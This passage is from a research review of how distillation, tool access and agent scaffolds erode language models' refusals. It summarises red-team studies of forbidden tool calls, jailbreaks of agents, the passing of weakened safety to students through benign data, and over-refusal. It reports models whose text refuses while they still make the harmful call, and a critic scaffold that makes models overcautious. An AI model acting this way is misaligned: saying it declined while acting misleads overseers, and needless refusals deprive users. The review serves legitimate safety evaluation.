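ThinkSafe reduced harmful replies the most while hardly changing over-refusal or reasoning. However, for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, STAR-1 produced slightly fewer harmful replies on another test, StrongReject (7.7% versus 9.6%), and a slightly higher reasoning score. The methods also differ in their training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the examples.

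Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using the student's own replies. Let p be the student's distribution of replies to a prompt, s the share of those replies that pass the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of the replies that pass. For any distribution r that contains only passing replies,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log s + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

The first term does not depend on who writes the replies. The second is zero only when r equals p⁺, meaning the examples are the student's own passing replies in their natural proportions. If 20% of the student's replies pass, the smallest possible change is −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and any other distribution of replies makes it larger. ThinkSafe does not reach this minimum on harmful prompts because its instruction to refuse alters the proportions. A smaller change gives the training less to overwrite, but it does not guarantee that the student keeps its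 abilities.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy distillation to make an even narrower change. The teacher is a copy of the student with the refusal direction added to its activations, which makes it refuse almost everything. The student writes replies to just 100 harmful prompts, and a reverse KL loss moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss counts only 50 tokens linked to refusal, such as "Sorry" and "illegal".

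Average harmful compliance over seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3-4B. It fell less for Llama-3.2-3B, from 5.3% to 4.1%, and for Llama-3-8B, from 3.8% to 3.5%. Average scores on general abilities changed by less than 1 point in all four models.

The result depends heavily on which tokens are chosen. When the researchers selected them from the ordinary model's replies instead of the teacher's refusals, the list for Llama-3-8B filled with line breaks. Training then taught the model to insert empty paragraphs, and harmful compliance on one test rose from 1% to 75%. The student may also pick up the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests, which the main tests do not measure.

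*ThinkSafe* and *SafeSteer* draw on refusals that the student can already produce, so they show that distillation can strengthen existing refusals, but not that a student can inherit them from a different model. The o1-mini experiment tests inheritance more directly. Its results suggest that simple refusals can pass from teacher to student, but that a teacher's subtler judgement about what to answer is harder to copy.

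### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a teacher's traits from examples that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. The earlier point about missing refusals still holds, because it assumed two teachers with identical outputs on every training prompt. In practice, a change that weakens a teacher's refusals can also slightly alter its replies to harmless prompts, and a student can learn from those differences.

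König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much weakened refusal passes on in this way. They subtracted the refusal direction from a teacher's activations at several strengths and collected its replies to 1,000 benign prompts. They trained one student on the replies at each strength, and a control student on replies from the unaltered teacher. The transfer ratio is

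τ = (student's harmful compliance − control student's) / (altered teacher's harmful compliance − unaltered teacher's).

A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's change reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. The next table shows harmful compliance on 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

| Strength of the change | Llama 2 7B teacher | Llama 2 7B student | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Qwen2.5 7B student |
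|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

At the greatest strength, τ was (33 − 2)/(97 − 1) = 0.32 for Llama and (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen. Llama's students stayed almost as safe as the control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, whereas Qwen's students became less safe much earlier. Checking the training text for harmful content would not have prevented the loss of safety, because all the prompts were benign.

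The largest effects are much bigger than chance would produce with 100 requests, but their cause is less certain. König and colleagues did not test a teacher altered in a random direction, so they cannot rule out that any strong disturbance would have had a similar effect. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs on the safety test were degenerate. Each teacher and its students came from the same model family, and earlier work suggests that the effect may disappear between unrelated models. The ratio measures only the spread of weakened refusal. It is still unknown whether a teacher with strong refusals can strengthen a student's refusals through benign data.

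The control students, trained on 1,000 benign replies from an unaltered model of the same family, had harmful compliance rates of 2% and 6%, close to their teachers' 1% and 4%. Gemma's refusals weakened far more after it was trained on Dolly's reference answers. The models, tests and amounts of data differ, but the contrast fits Lee and colleagues' argument that training disturbs a student less when the examples resemble what it would have written itself.

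### What developers publish about their students

Developers do not consistently publish safety results for distilled models. Kini and colleagues checked the technical reports for several model families and found safety evaluations in those for Qwen2.5, the DeepSeek-R1 students, OpenAI's o1, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They found none in the reports for Qwen3 or for two smaller open reasoning projects, DeepScaleR and s1.

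A report's safety evaluation may not give each student's refusal rate, its over-refusal rate or a comparison with its starting model. Results for the teacher or for one student are a poor substitute, since harmful compliance among the six R1 students in the Chinese-language study ranged from 0.9% to 7.1%. Developers know exactly which model each student started from, so they could measure the effect of distillation more reliably than outsiders.

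## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse when it has tools?

A model that refuses harmful requests in chat often does not refuse them when it has tools. Unlike quantization and distillation, adding tools leaves the model's weights unchanged. It can still lower the refusal rate on harmful requests by between about 2 and more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model, what the tools do and how researchers score the result. Some models write a refusal but make the harmful tool call anyway.

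### Tool descriptions and tool calls

Before the conversation starts, the scaffold gives the model a description of each tool, usually in JSON, a common format for structured data. An invented payment tool might have this description:

```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Pay a supplier from the company account.",
  "parameters": {
    "payee": {"type": "string"},
    "amount": {"type": "number"},
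    "approval_code": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

To use the tool, the model writes a call such as this one:

```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Northgate Consulting",
    "amount": 4800,
    "approval_code": ""
  }
}
```

After the scaffold makes the payment, it adds the result to the conversation, and the model can make another call or write its final reply. A turn can contain both prose and a call, so the model can write a refusal and still request the payment.

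*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports two clear cases in which Google's Gemma 3 27B refused in its text but still produced a tool call. In one, a user asked it to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. The model wrote that it could not do this, that it would violate privacy rules and that it needed a patient ID. In the same turn, it called the record tool with the ID 12345, which the user had never mentioned, and requested protected health information. In the other, the model wrote that it had only simulated a call for a privileged legal file and would not execute it, but its output contained a valid call. The researchers recorded these calls without executing them, but a working scaffold would have executed both.

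A model can also refuse after it has acted. It may fetch confidential data, read it and then decline to pass it on. The user sees a refusal, but the tool has already run. This may do little damage if the tool is a search, but if the tool makes a payment, the refusal comes too late to prevent it.

AgentHarm (2024) found models "surprisingly compliant" with its malicious tasks, but it scored refusals and completed harm separately, so its results do not show how often both occurred in one run. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a web browser. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for this test, so 98% is not the rate for plain requests.

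### Forbidden calls by six leading models

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested how often six models make forbidden tool calls. They set up six imaginary workplaces, such as a drug company and a law firm, each with four or five mock tools that returned invented records. For each workplace, they used seven requests for forbidden data, some using jailbreak techniques, and two legitimate requests. They identified forbidden calls with fixed rules in code, not a judge model. With repeats and variations, this gave 17,420 usable runs.

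Each request ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt instructed the model to use the available tools to help. The safety prompt added instructions to check authorization first and explain any refusal. The tool-encouraging prompt instructed the model to call tools proactively. The table shows the share of harmful-request runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
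|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Claude's lead comes mostly from runs in which it called no tools, which made up 74% of its neutral runs. Cartagena and Teixeira also looked at only the runs with at least one tool call, and found that 11% to 24% of them had no forbidden call, depending on which of the six models was tested. They conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools and does not choose calls much more safely.

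This conclusion may be unfair to Claude. In this test, a model refuses a harmful request by making no tool call, so excluding runs without a call excludes most of the refusals. A model that declined 99 of 100 harmful requests without a call and failed on the last would score 0%. A better check is whether the model also avoids tools when the request is legitimate. Gupta and colleagues reported that Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests but also on only 40% of benign ones, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of Command R's apparent safety therefore comes from a general tendency to avoid tools. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation. Its share of runs without any call rose from 7% to 35% under the tool-encouraging prompt, for reasons nobody has established.

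Models also sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in writing within the same run. Under the safety prompt, this happened in 219 runs, or about 5%. GPT-5.2 did this most under the tool-encouraging prompt, where 211 of its 266 written refusals (79%) followed a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, written after all calls had finished, so in some of these runs the model may have looked up the data and then declined to share it.

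The results show that a written refusal is unreliable evidence that a model took no action. Every run in this study had tools, so the results don't measure how much the tools lowered refusal.

### The same requests with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues made that comparison with 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and one with tools and added pressure. Claude Opus 5 judged the chat replies, and 20 coded rules identified unsafe tool calls. The main measure is the share of requests that a model refused in chat but answered with an unsafe call when it had tools. The last column, calculated from the other published rates, shows how often the model made an unsafe call on requests it had not refused in chat.

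| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models were less likely to make an unsafe call if they had refused the request in chat, but the difference was small for Qwen. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, yet Qwen made unsafe calls on more than twice as many of the refused requests. Under added pressure, the rate of unsafe calls on refused requests rose from 52% to 66% for Qwen and slightly for Mistral, but did not rise for the other three. Part of the gap between the chat and tool versions may come from the wording, because the tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not mention any.

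Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found a similar mismatch between what models wrote and which tools they called in seven models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a tool for reading web pages, a relevant web address and one of 296 harmful requests based on HarmBench. The models called the tool on 8% to 90% of the requests, and 33.6% of those calls came with a written refusal. After a call, 74.5% of replies on average were harmful.

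A tester should check the replies as well as the calls, because a test that counted only calls would have ranked Mistral 7B, one of the least safe of the seven models, as the safest. It called the reader on only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate, but 64.5% of its replies without a call were harmful because it answered from its own knowledge.

### Is every forbidden call wrong?

Some forbidden calls are not clearly wrong. One of Cartagena and Teixeira's prompts contains the request "Pull together everything on the patients in trial NCT-2024-7891". A researcher running the trial could reasonably make this request without the jailbreak around it. Whether the call is wrong depends on who is asking and what the company allows, and the model may not know either.

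A model may also assume that something else will stop an unauthorized user. In one run, a prompt told Claude to play an evil character who ignores security rules. Claude identified this as a jailbreak attempt and decided not to play the character, but it still tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. A separate program blocked the calls, but in a company without one, the same reasoning would have exposed the secrets.

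Treating lookups more leniently would still leave failures, because the models sometimes passed the data on. Under the neutral prompt, the final reply included invented personal data from a forbidden call in 11% of Claude's runs and in 42% to 57% of the other models' runs.

Gupta and colleagues wrote requests that usually make the bad intent plain, for example by asking to see client details "outside my normal access". But one of their rules also flags a call with an empty approval field, like the payment call shown earlier, even though a well-built payment system would reject it. Nawal and colleagues point out that fetching a page can be the right step even after a harmful request, for instance when a moderator wants to classify the page, so they measured harm in the reply rather than in the call. AgentHarm's tasks are malicious by design, so there is less doubt about whether a call is harmful.

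### Which part of the agent set-up lowers refusal?

An agent's context differs from a chat in several ways at once. Rodríguez and colleagues added the differences in steps, using the same harmful AgentHarm requests with eight open models:

1. In plain chat, the model had no tools and an instruction to answer in prose.
2. Agent wording in the system prompt then told the model that it was an autonomous assistant with real tools, but no tools were present.
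3. Next, the tools became visible, including the one needed for the harmful task, while the user's message still asked for an answer in prose.
4. Finally, the user's message told the model to carry out the task with the tools.

The table shows the refusal rate on the harmful requests at each step.

| Model | Chat | Agent wording | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
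| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Agent wording alone changed refusal rates little and sometimes raised them. Showing the models tools lowered refusal in all eight, and adding an instruction to act lowered it further. Between plain chat and this last step, refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. When the researchers removed the system prompt sentence that told the model to issue tool calls, visible tools still lowered refusal by 6 to 39 points.

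The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the chat and tool runs were scored differently. A judge model labelled the chat replies, while a program checked whether the replies with tools called the function that the harmful task required. If every reply without that call counted as a refusal, then failed attempts to comply also counted as refusals, and the true drop is larger. But the chat refusal rates may be too high. AgentHarm's prompts ask for actions that a model without tools cannot perform, and the models also refused 23% to 61% of the benign versions in chat, not counting replies that only mentioned missing tools. Some chat refusals may therefore be a reaction to an odd request rather than to its harm. Neither problem could plausibly account for a fall from 94.1% to 9.6%.

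Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, looked for the part of a tool's description that matters. They compared the usual JSON with a plain-text version that keeps the same information. For the payment tool, it might look like this:

```
send_payment(payee, amount, approval_code)
- Pay a supplier from the company account.
- payee: the supplier to pay
- amount: the sum to pay
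- approval_code: the code that authorizes the payment
```

The study used AUROC to measure how well a refusal direction taken from chat separated harmful from benign requests in each context. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen benign one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Context | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
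|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| JSON tool descriptions added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON descriptions with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The JSON descriptions caused the largest drop in every model. Rewriting them as plain text reversed most of the drop, but replacing their meaningful words with nonsense had little effect. A longer chat prompt without tools caused a much smaller drop, so length is not the main cause. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use has taught models to treat JSON descriptions as a cue to act. However, the table shows activations, which can change without changing behaviour. Llama refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat and 3% in the full agent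 context, but the researchers did not report its refusal rate as an agent with plain-text descriptions.

Tools can lower refusal even when the tools are harmless. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that accept images as well as text. The tools only examined the image, for example by zooming in or reading its text, so any harm lay in the model's written answer. With these tools, every model refused less often on each of three sets of harmful requests. The share of requests that models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share rose from 20.8% to 25.5%.

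When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, models failed to refuse about as often (34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool). This suggests that the information from the tools was not the main cause of the added failures. Prompt format also made little difference. Among the five commercial models, tools raised failures by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 with a structured one. These increases are much smaller than most of those in the AgentHarm comparison, where the tools could carry out the harmful task itself.

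### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model with tools might refuse less because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and complies anyway. Rodríguez and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. They took a direction in the model's chat activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and tested it on prompts with tools. It still separated them with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 in chat.

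They then compared requests at the same position along a harm direction. The models refused nearly all of them in chat, but with tools they tended to refuse only those beyond a certain point. Suppose three harmful requests score 2, 5 and 8 along this direction. A model that refuses above 1 in chat but only above 6 with tools would refuse all three in chat and only the last with tools, even though the scores are the same. In line with this, the gap between chat and tools was largest for the requests that the models represented as least harmful. Among the lowest third, refusal rates were 43 to 98 points lower with tools.

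The position of the chat threshold is less certain because in five of the eight models it lay below every harmful request in the test. In those models, the chat threshold is lower than the tool threshold, but the data don't show by how much. The analysis shows how refusal varies with position along the direction, but not what sets the threshold.

In four of the five models Gupta and colleagues tested, activations lay less far along the refusal direction when tools were present, and a lower position predicted unsafe calls (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). But they calculated this direction from harmful and benign requests, so it is closer to what Rodríguez and colleagues call a harm direction. Rodríguez and colleagues also saw a drop along that direction, but it was no larger than the typical shift along random directions. Tools seem to move a model's activations in general, not just away from harm.

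To test whether the lower position causes unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation with a value from another run. Here they restored the position that the matching chat prompt had produced:

x′ = x + (h_chat − h_tool) × r,

where x is the activation with tools, r is the refusal direction, and h_chat and h_tool are the positions along r in the two runs. If the lower position were the whole cause, the unsafe calls should disappear.

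| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Most unsafe calls remained in four of the five models. Where they disappeared, the model usually made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls it still made were unsafe. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model makes a call than on which call it makes. It also controls refusal imperfectly, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often. The remaining unsafe calls may therefore have causes that a single direction does not capture.

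Pan and colleagues had more success with a different direction. They took the average change in activations when JSON replaced plain text, and subtracted it from Llama 3.1 8B's activations while the model ran as an agent. At a moderate strength, refusal of harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 47.5% and harmful calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable. They did not report a control with a random direction, but random disruption would be more likely to produce broken output than this many valid refusals.

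Refusals may also be easier to overcome when a model has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues used an automatic attack that adds a string of text to the prompt and improves it step by step. Within 40 steps, it overcame every refusal tested when Llama 3.1 70B had tools, and none in chat. However, each model was tested on only 8 to 12 requests. The attack also aimed for a tool call when the model had tools and for the words "Sure, here is" in chat, and one may be easier to produce than the other.

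One proposed explanation is that safety training mostly rewards refusals in text, so refusals may not generalize to tool calls. None of these studies traced the behaviour to a stage of training.

### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is a safety prompt, though its effect depends heavily on the model. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, it raised the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points over the neutral prompt. Gupta and colleagues found that a safety prompt cut unsafe calls on requests refused in chat from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. When Nawal and colleagues combined a safety warning with a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls, models still made calls on 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

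Pan and colleagues propose SafeKeep, which separates the decision to refuse from tool use. The model first classifies the request as safe or unsafe to carry out, using plain-text descriptions of the tools. If the request is classified as unsafe, the scaffold blocks the tools and starts the reply with a refusal. Otherwise the agent continues with the usual JSON descriptions. The researchers compared SafeKeep with a safety prompt and with a version that keeps the JSON descriptions during the safety check.

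The study tested four models on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks and 176 benign counterparts, and reported each model's accuracy over both sets combined. The last column shows the share of benign tasks handled correctly, calculated as 2 × accuracy − refusal rate on harmful tasks. This assumes that a harmful task counts as correct only when the model refuses it.

| Method | Harmful tasks refused | Overall accuracy | Benign tasks handled correctly |
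|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 23.8% | 60.9% | 98% |
| Safety prompt | 41.9% | 65.7% | 90% |
| Safety check with JSON | 45.0% | 65.0% | 85% |
| SafeKeep | 70.6% | 79.6% | 89% |

SafeKeep therefore raises accuracy but lowers benign performance by about 9 points. A safety prompt lowers benign performance by nearly as much and prevents far less harm. In one exception to the averages, the check with JSON refused more harmful tasks than SafeKeep did on GPT-5.4 mini (66.4% versus 57.4%), but by the same calculation it handled only 57% of benign tasks correctly, compared with 87% for SafeKeep.

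Developers can also make refusal one of the actions an agent may take. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a training method in which the model writes a plan and, if it decides one is needed, a safety check. It then calls a tool, gives an answer or calls a special refusal tool that ends the task. The model makes four attempts at each training task. A judge compares every pair of attempts, and each attempt earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie. An attempt that refuses at once can therefore score higher than one that refuses only after causing some damage.

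The researchers trained three open models in this way and gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same structure without training them. The table shows refusal rates on AgentHarm before and after.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% |
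| GPT-5 | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% |

Over-refusal rose in four of the five models. Phi-4, which had refused far too many benign tasks, became more useful but also refused fewer harmful ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had no refusal mechanism in the baseline test, so their zeros do not mean that they carried out every harmful task. GPT-5 scored 0.11 out of 1 for completing harmful tasks, compared with 0.68 for benign ones. The jump from zero to more than 90% therefore overstates the improvement.

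Training a model to refuse in text sometimes also makes it refuse to call tools. Nawal and colleagues trained each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 benign requests with normal answers, none of which involved tools. Calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 61.5 for Mistral Nemo 12B, and all three still made the call on at least 94.9% of benign requests. The results for the other four are less clear, because Llama 3.2 3B called the tool on only 80.7% of benign requests, Qwen2.5 7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool on benign requests. Each model was trained only once, so another run might give different results. Still, the three successes are evidence that refusing in words and refusing to act are not completely separate.

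For requests that included an image, Takehi and colleagues repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, which reduced failures to refuse by an average of 7.6%. They did not measure the effect on benign requests.

A separate program can also block forbidden calls without changing the model. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on such a program, the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but the share of replies containing invented personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. How much such a program disrupts legitimate use depends on how well its rules fit the work. The same rules flagged a call in 3.8% of legitimate runs overall, in none of Claude's and in 14.2% of DeepSeek's. In one flagged run, DeepSeek had to check a single setting, found it, and then also requested the entire configuration file.

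## Do multi-step and multi-agent scaffolds change refusal?

Some multi-step and multi-agent scaffolds lower refusal, in a few cases by tens of percentage points, while others barely change it, so extra steps or model calls do not by themselves make a model refuse less. The same scaffold can also affect two models very differently. The results seem to depend on what information and instructions the model gets in each call. The largest study of multi-step scaffolds contains few harmful requests, so most of the evidence on harmful compliance comes from smaller tests.

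### One question in three scaffolds

Gringras compared three common designs with a direct call to the model. An invented question shows how they differ: "Two colleagues, aged 25 and 68, were setting up a printer. Who found it difficult?" The options are (A) the 25-year-old, (B) the 68-year-old and (C) the passage does not say. The right answer is C, and a model that picks B has probably relied on a stereotype.

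In ReAct, the model writes a thought, such as "I should check whether the passage says who struggled", and then an action, such as searching the text for a word. The scaffold returns the result, and the cycle can repeat before the model answers. Gringras allowed up to five rounds and supplied three harmless tools: a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt itself. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. The other runs needed one model call, so they were close to a direct call with a request to reason first.

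In the multi-agent critic scaffold, the model answers the printer question, and a second call to the same model checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model may then revise its answer once.

In map-reduce delegation, one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final "reducer" call combines the answers. One worker might receive "What does the passage say about the two colleagues?" and another "Which age groups find new office equipment difficult?" Each worker receives only its own sub-question, so the second could reasonably answer that older people report more trouble. The reducer receives that answer along with the original question and its options, which may make it more likely to choose B.

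### Small averages and large differences

Gringras tested six models on 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. The October 2026 version of the study reports 60,112 scored runs. On average, 75.9% of answers were safe with a direct call, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the critic fell within Gringras's preset 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

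"Safe" means something different in each benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. The fourth combines XSTest with OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The combined set contains 375 safe prompts and 125 unsafe ones. Fewer than 5% of the questions across all four benchmarks are requests that a model should refuse, so the overall averages barely measure compliance with harmful requests.

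Some changes also cancel out in the averages. The table shows the percentage-point change in each score for questions with results both in the scaffold and in a direct call.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic made models too cautious on BBQ. When the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, because models more often claimed the answer could not be determined. The wording of the review probably matters more than the extra calls. In a separate test, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied the instructions. Neutral instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, but strong warnings about bias lowered it by 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points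 (Mistral Large 2).

Map-reduce raised the combined XSTest and OR-Bench score mainly because models refused fewer safe prompts. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on them fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, a difference of 14 prompts out of 125.

Other models probably did the same. Average over-refusal fell by 13.7 points, and three-quarters of the prompts are safe, so this alone should have raised the score by 0.75 × 13.7, or about 10.3 points. Without the matching used in the table, the score rose by only 8.4 points, so refusal of the unsafe prompts must have fallen by (10.3 − 8.4) / 0.25, or about 8 points. This estimate is rough because Gringras excluded some runs, but it suggests that map-reduce made models refuse less often whether or not a request was harmful.

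### How delegation changed the questions

Much of the loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA may come from the format of the questions. Gringras traced 150 questions through map-reduce and found signs of answer options in 75 of them. The options rarely reached the workers, appearing in none of the inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

Gringras then gave every worker the options and a note to consider them. The table shows how many of 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions each model answered safely.

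| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Restoring the options recovered most of the loss in three models, less than half in GPT-5.2 and none in Llama 4. The added note also changed the workers' instructions, so restoring the options may not account for all of the recovery.

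Question format affects scores even without a multi-step scaffold. When Gringras asked 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, the open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. Part of these differences may come from the scoring, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model labelled the open-ended ones.

If open questions score higher, hiding the options from workers should not lower the score by itself. A more likely cause is that the workers answered altered questions and the reducer then had to turn their answers back into a choice. Two other tests fit this explanation. When three workers each received the whole question, the combined scores barely differed from those of direct calls. On 50 BBQ questions given to DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a LangChain version,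 whose workers also see the original question, lowered it by 4 points.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

In the sycophancy test, a user describes their background and views and then asks for an opinion. An answer is safe if it does not simply match the user's views. Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 49.0% of the time with a direct call and 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over five models barely changed, from 33.8% to 34.2%, so it would not have predicted either model's result.

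One possible reason is that some models carry the user's views into the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the questions, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. When Opus mentioned them, only 18.7% of its answers were safe, compared with 46.0% when it did not. But DeepSeek mentioned them most often, for 58.0% of the questions, and its score fell by only 4.2 points. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results and did not test whether removing the user's views would change the answers.

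### Harmful requests in scientific agents

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested harmful requests inside complete research agents. Four OpenAI models received 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more dangerous, first without a scaffold and then inside five scientific scaffolds. Each request ran three times. The table shows the share of plain requests, with no jailbreak, that got at least one harmful reply in the three runs.

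| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request accounts for 2 percentage points, so many of the small differences could be chance. The rise from 2% to 20%, or from one request to ten, is harder to attribute to chance (p ≤ 0.012), although it is one of 20 comparisons. DrugAgent's effect on GPT-5.2 is far too large to attribute to chance.

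The scaffolds' purposes do not explain their different effects on GPT-5.2's harmful compliance. CACTUS and ChemToolAgent both connect a model to chemistry tools, but only ChemToolAgent clearly raised harmful compliance. STELLA and Biomni are both biomedical research agents, but only Biomni clearly raised it. DrugAgent, in which several agents cooperate on programs for drug discovery, had the largest effect.

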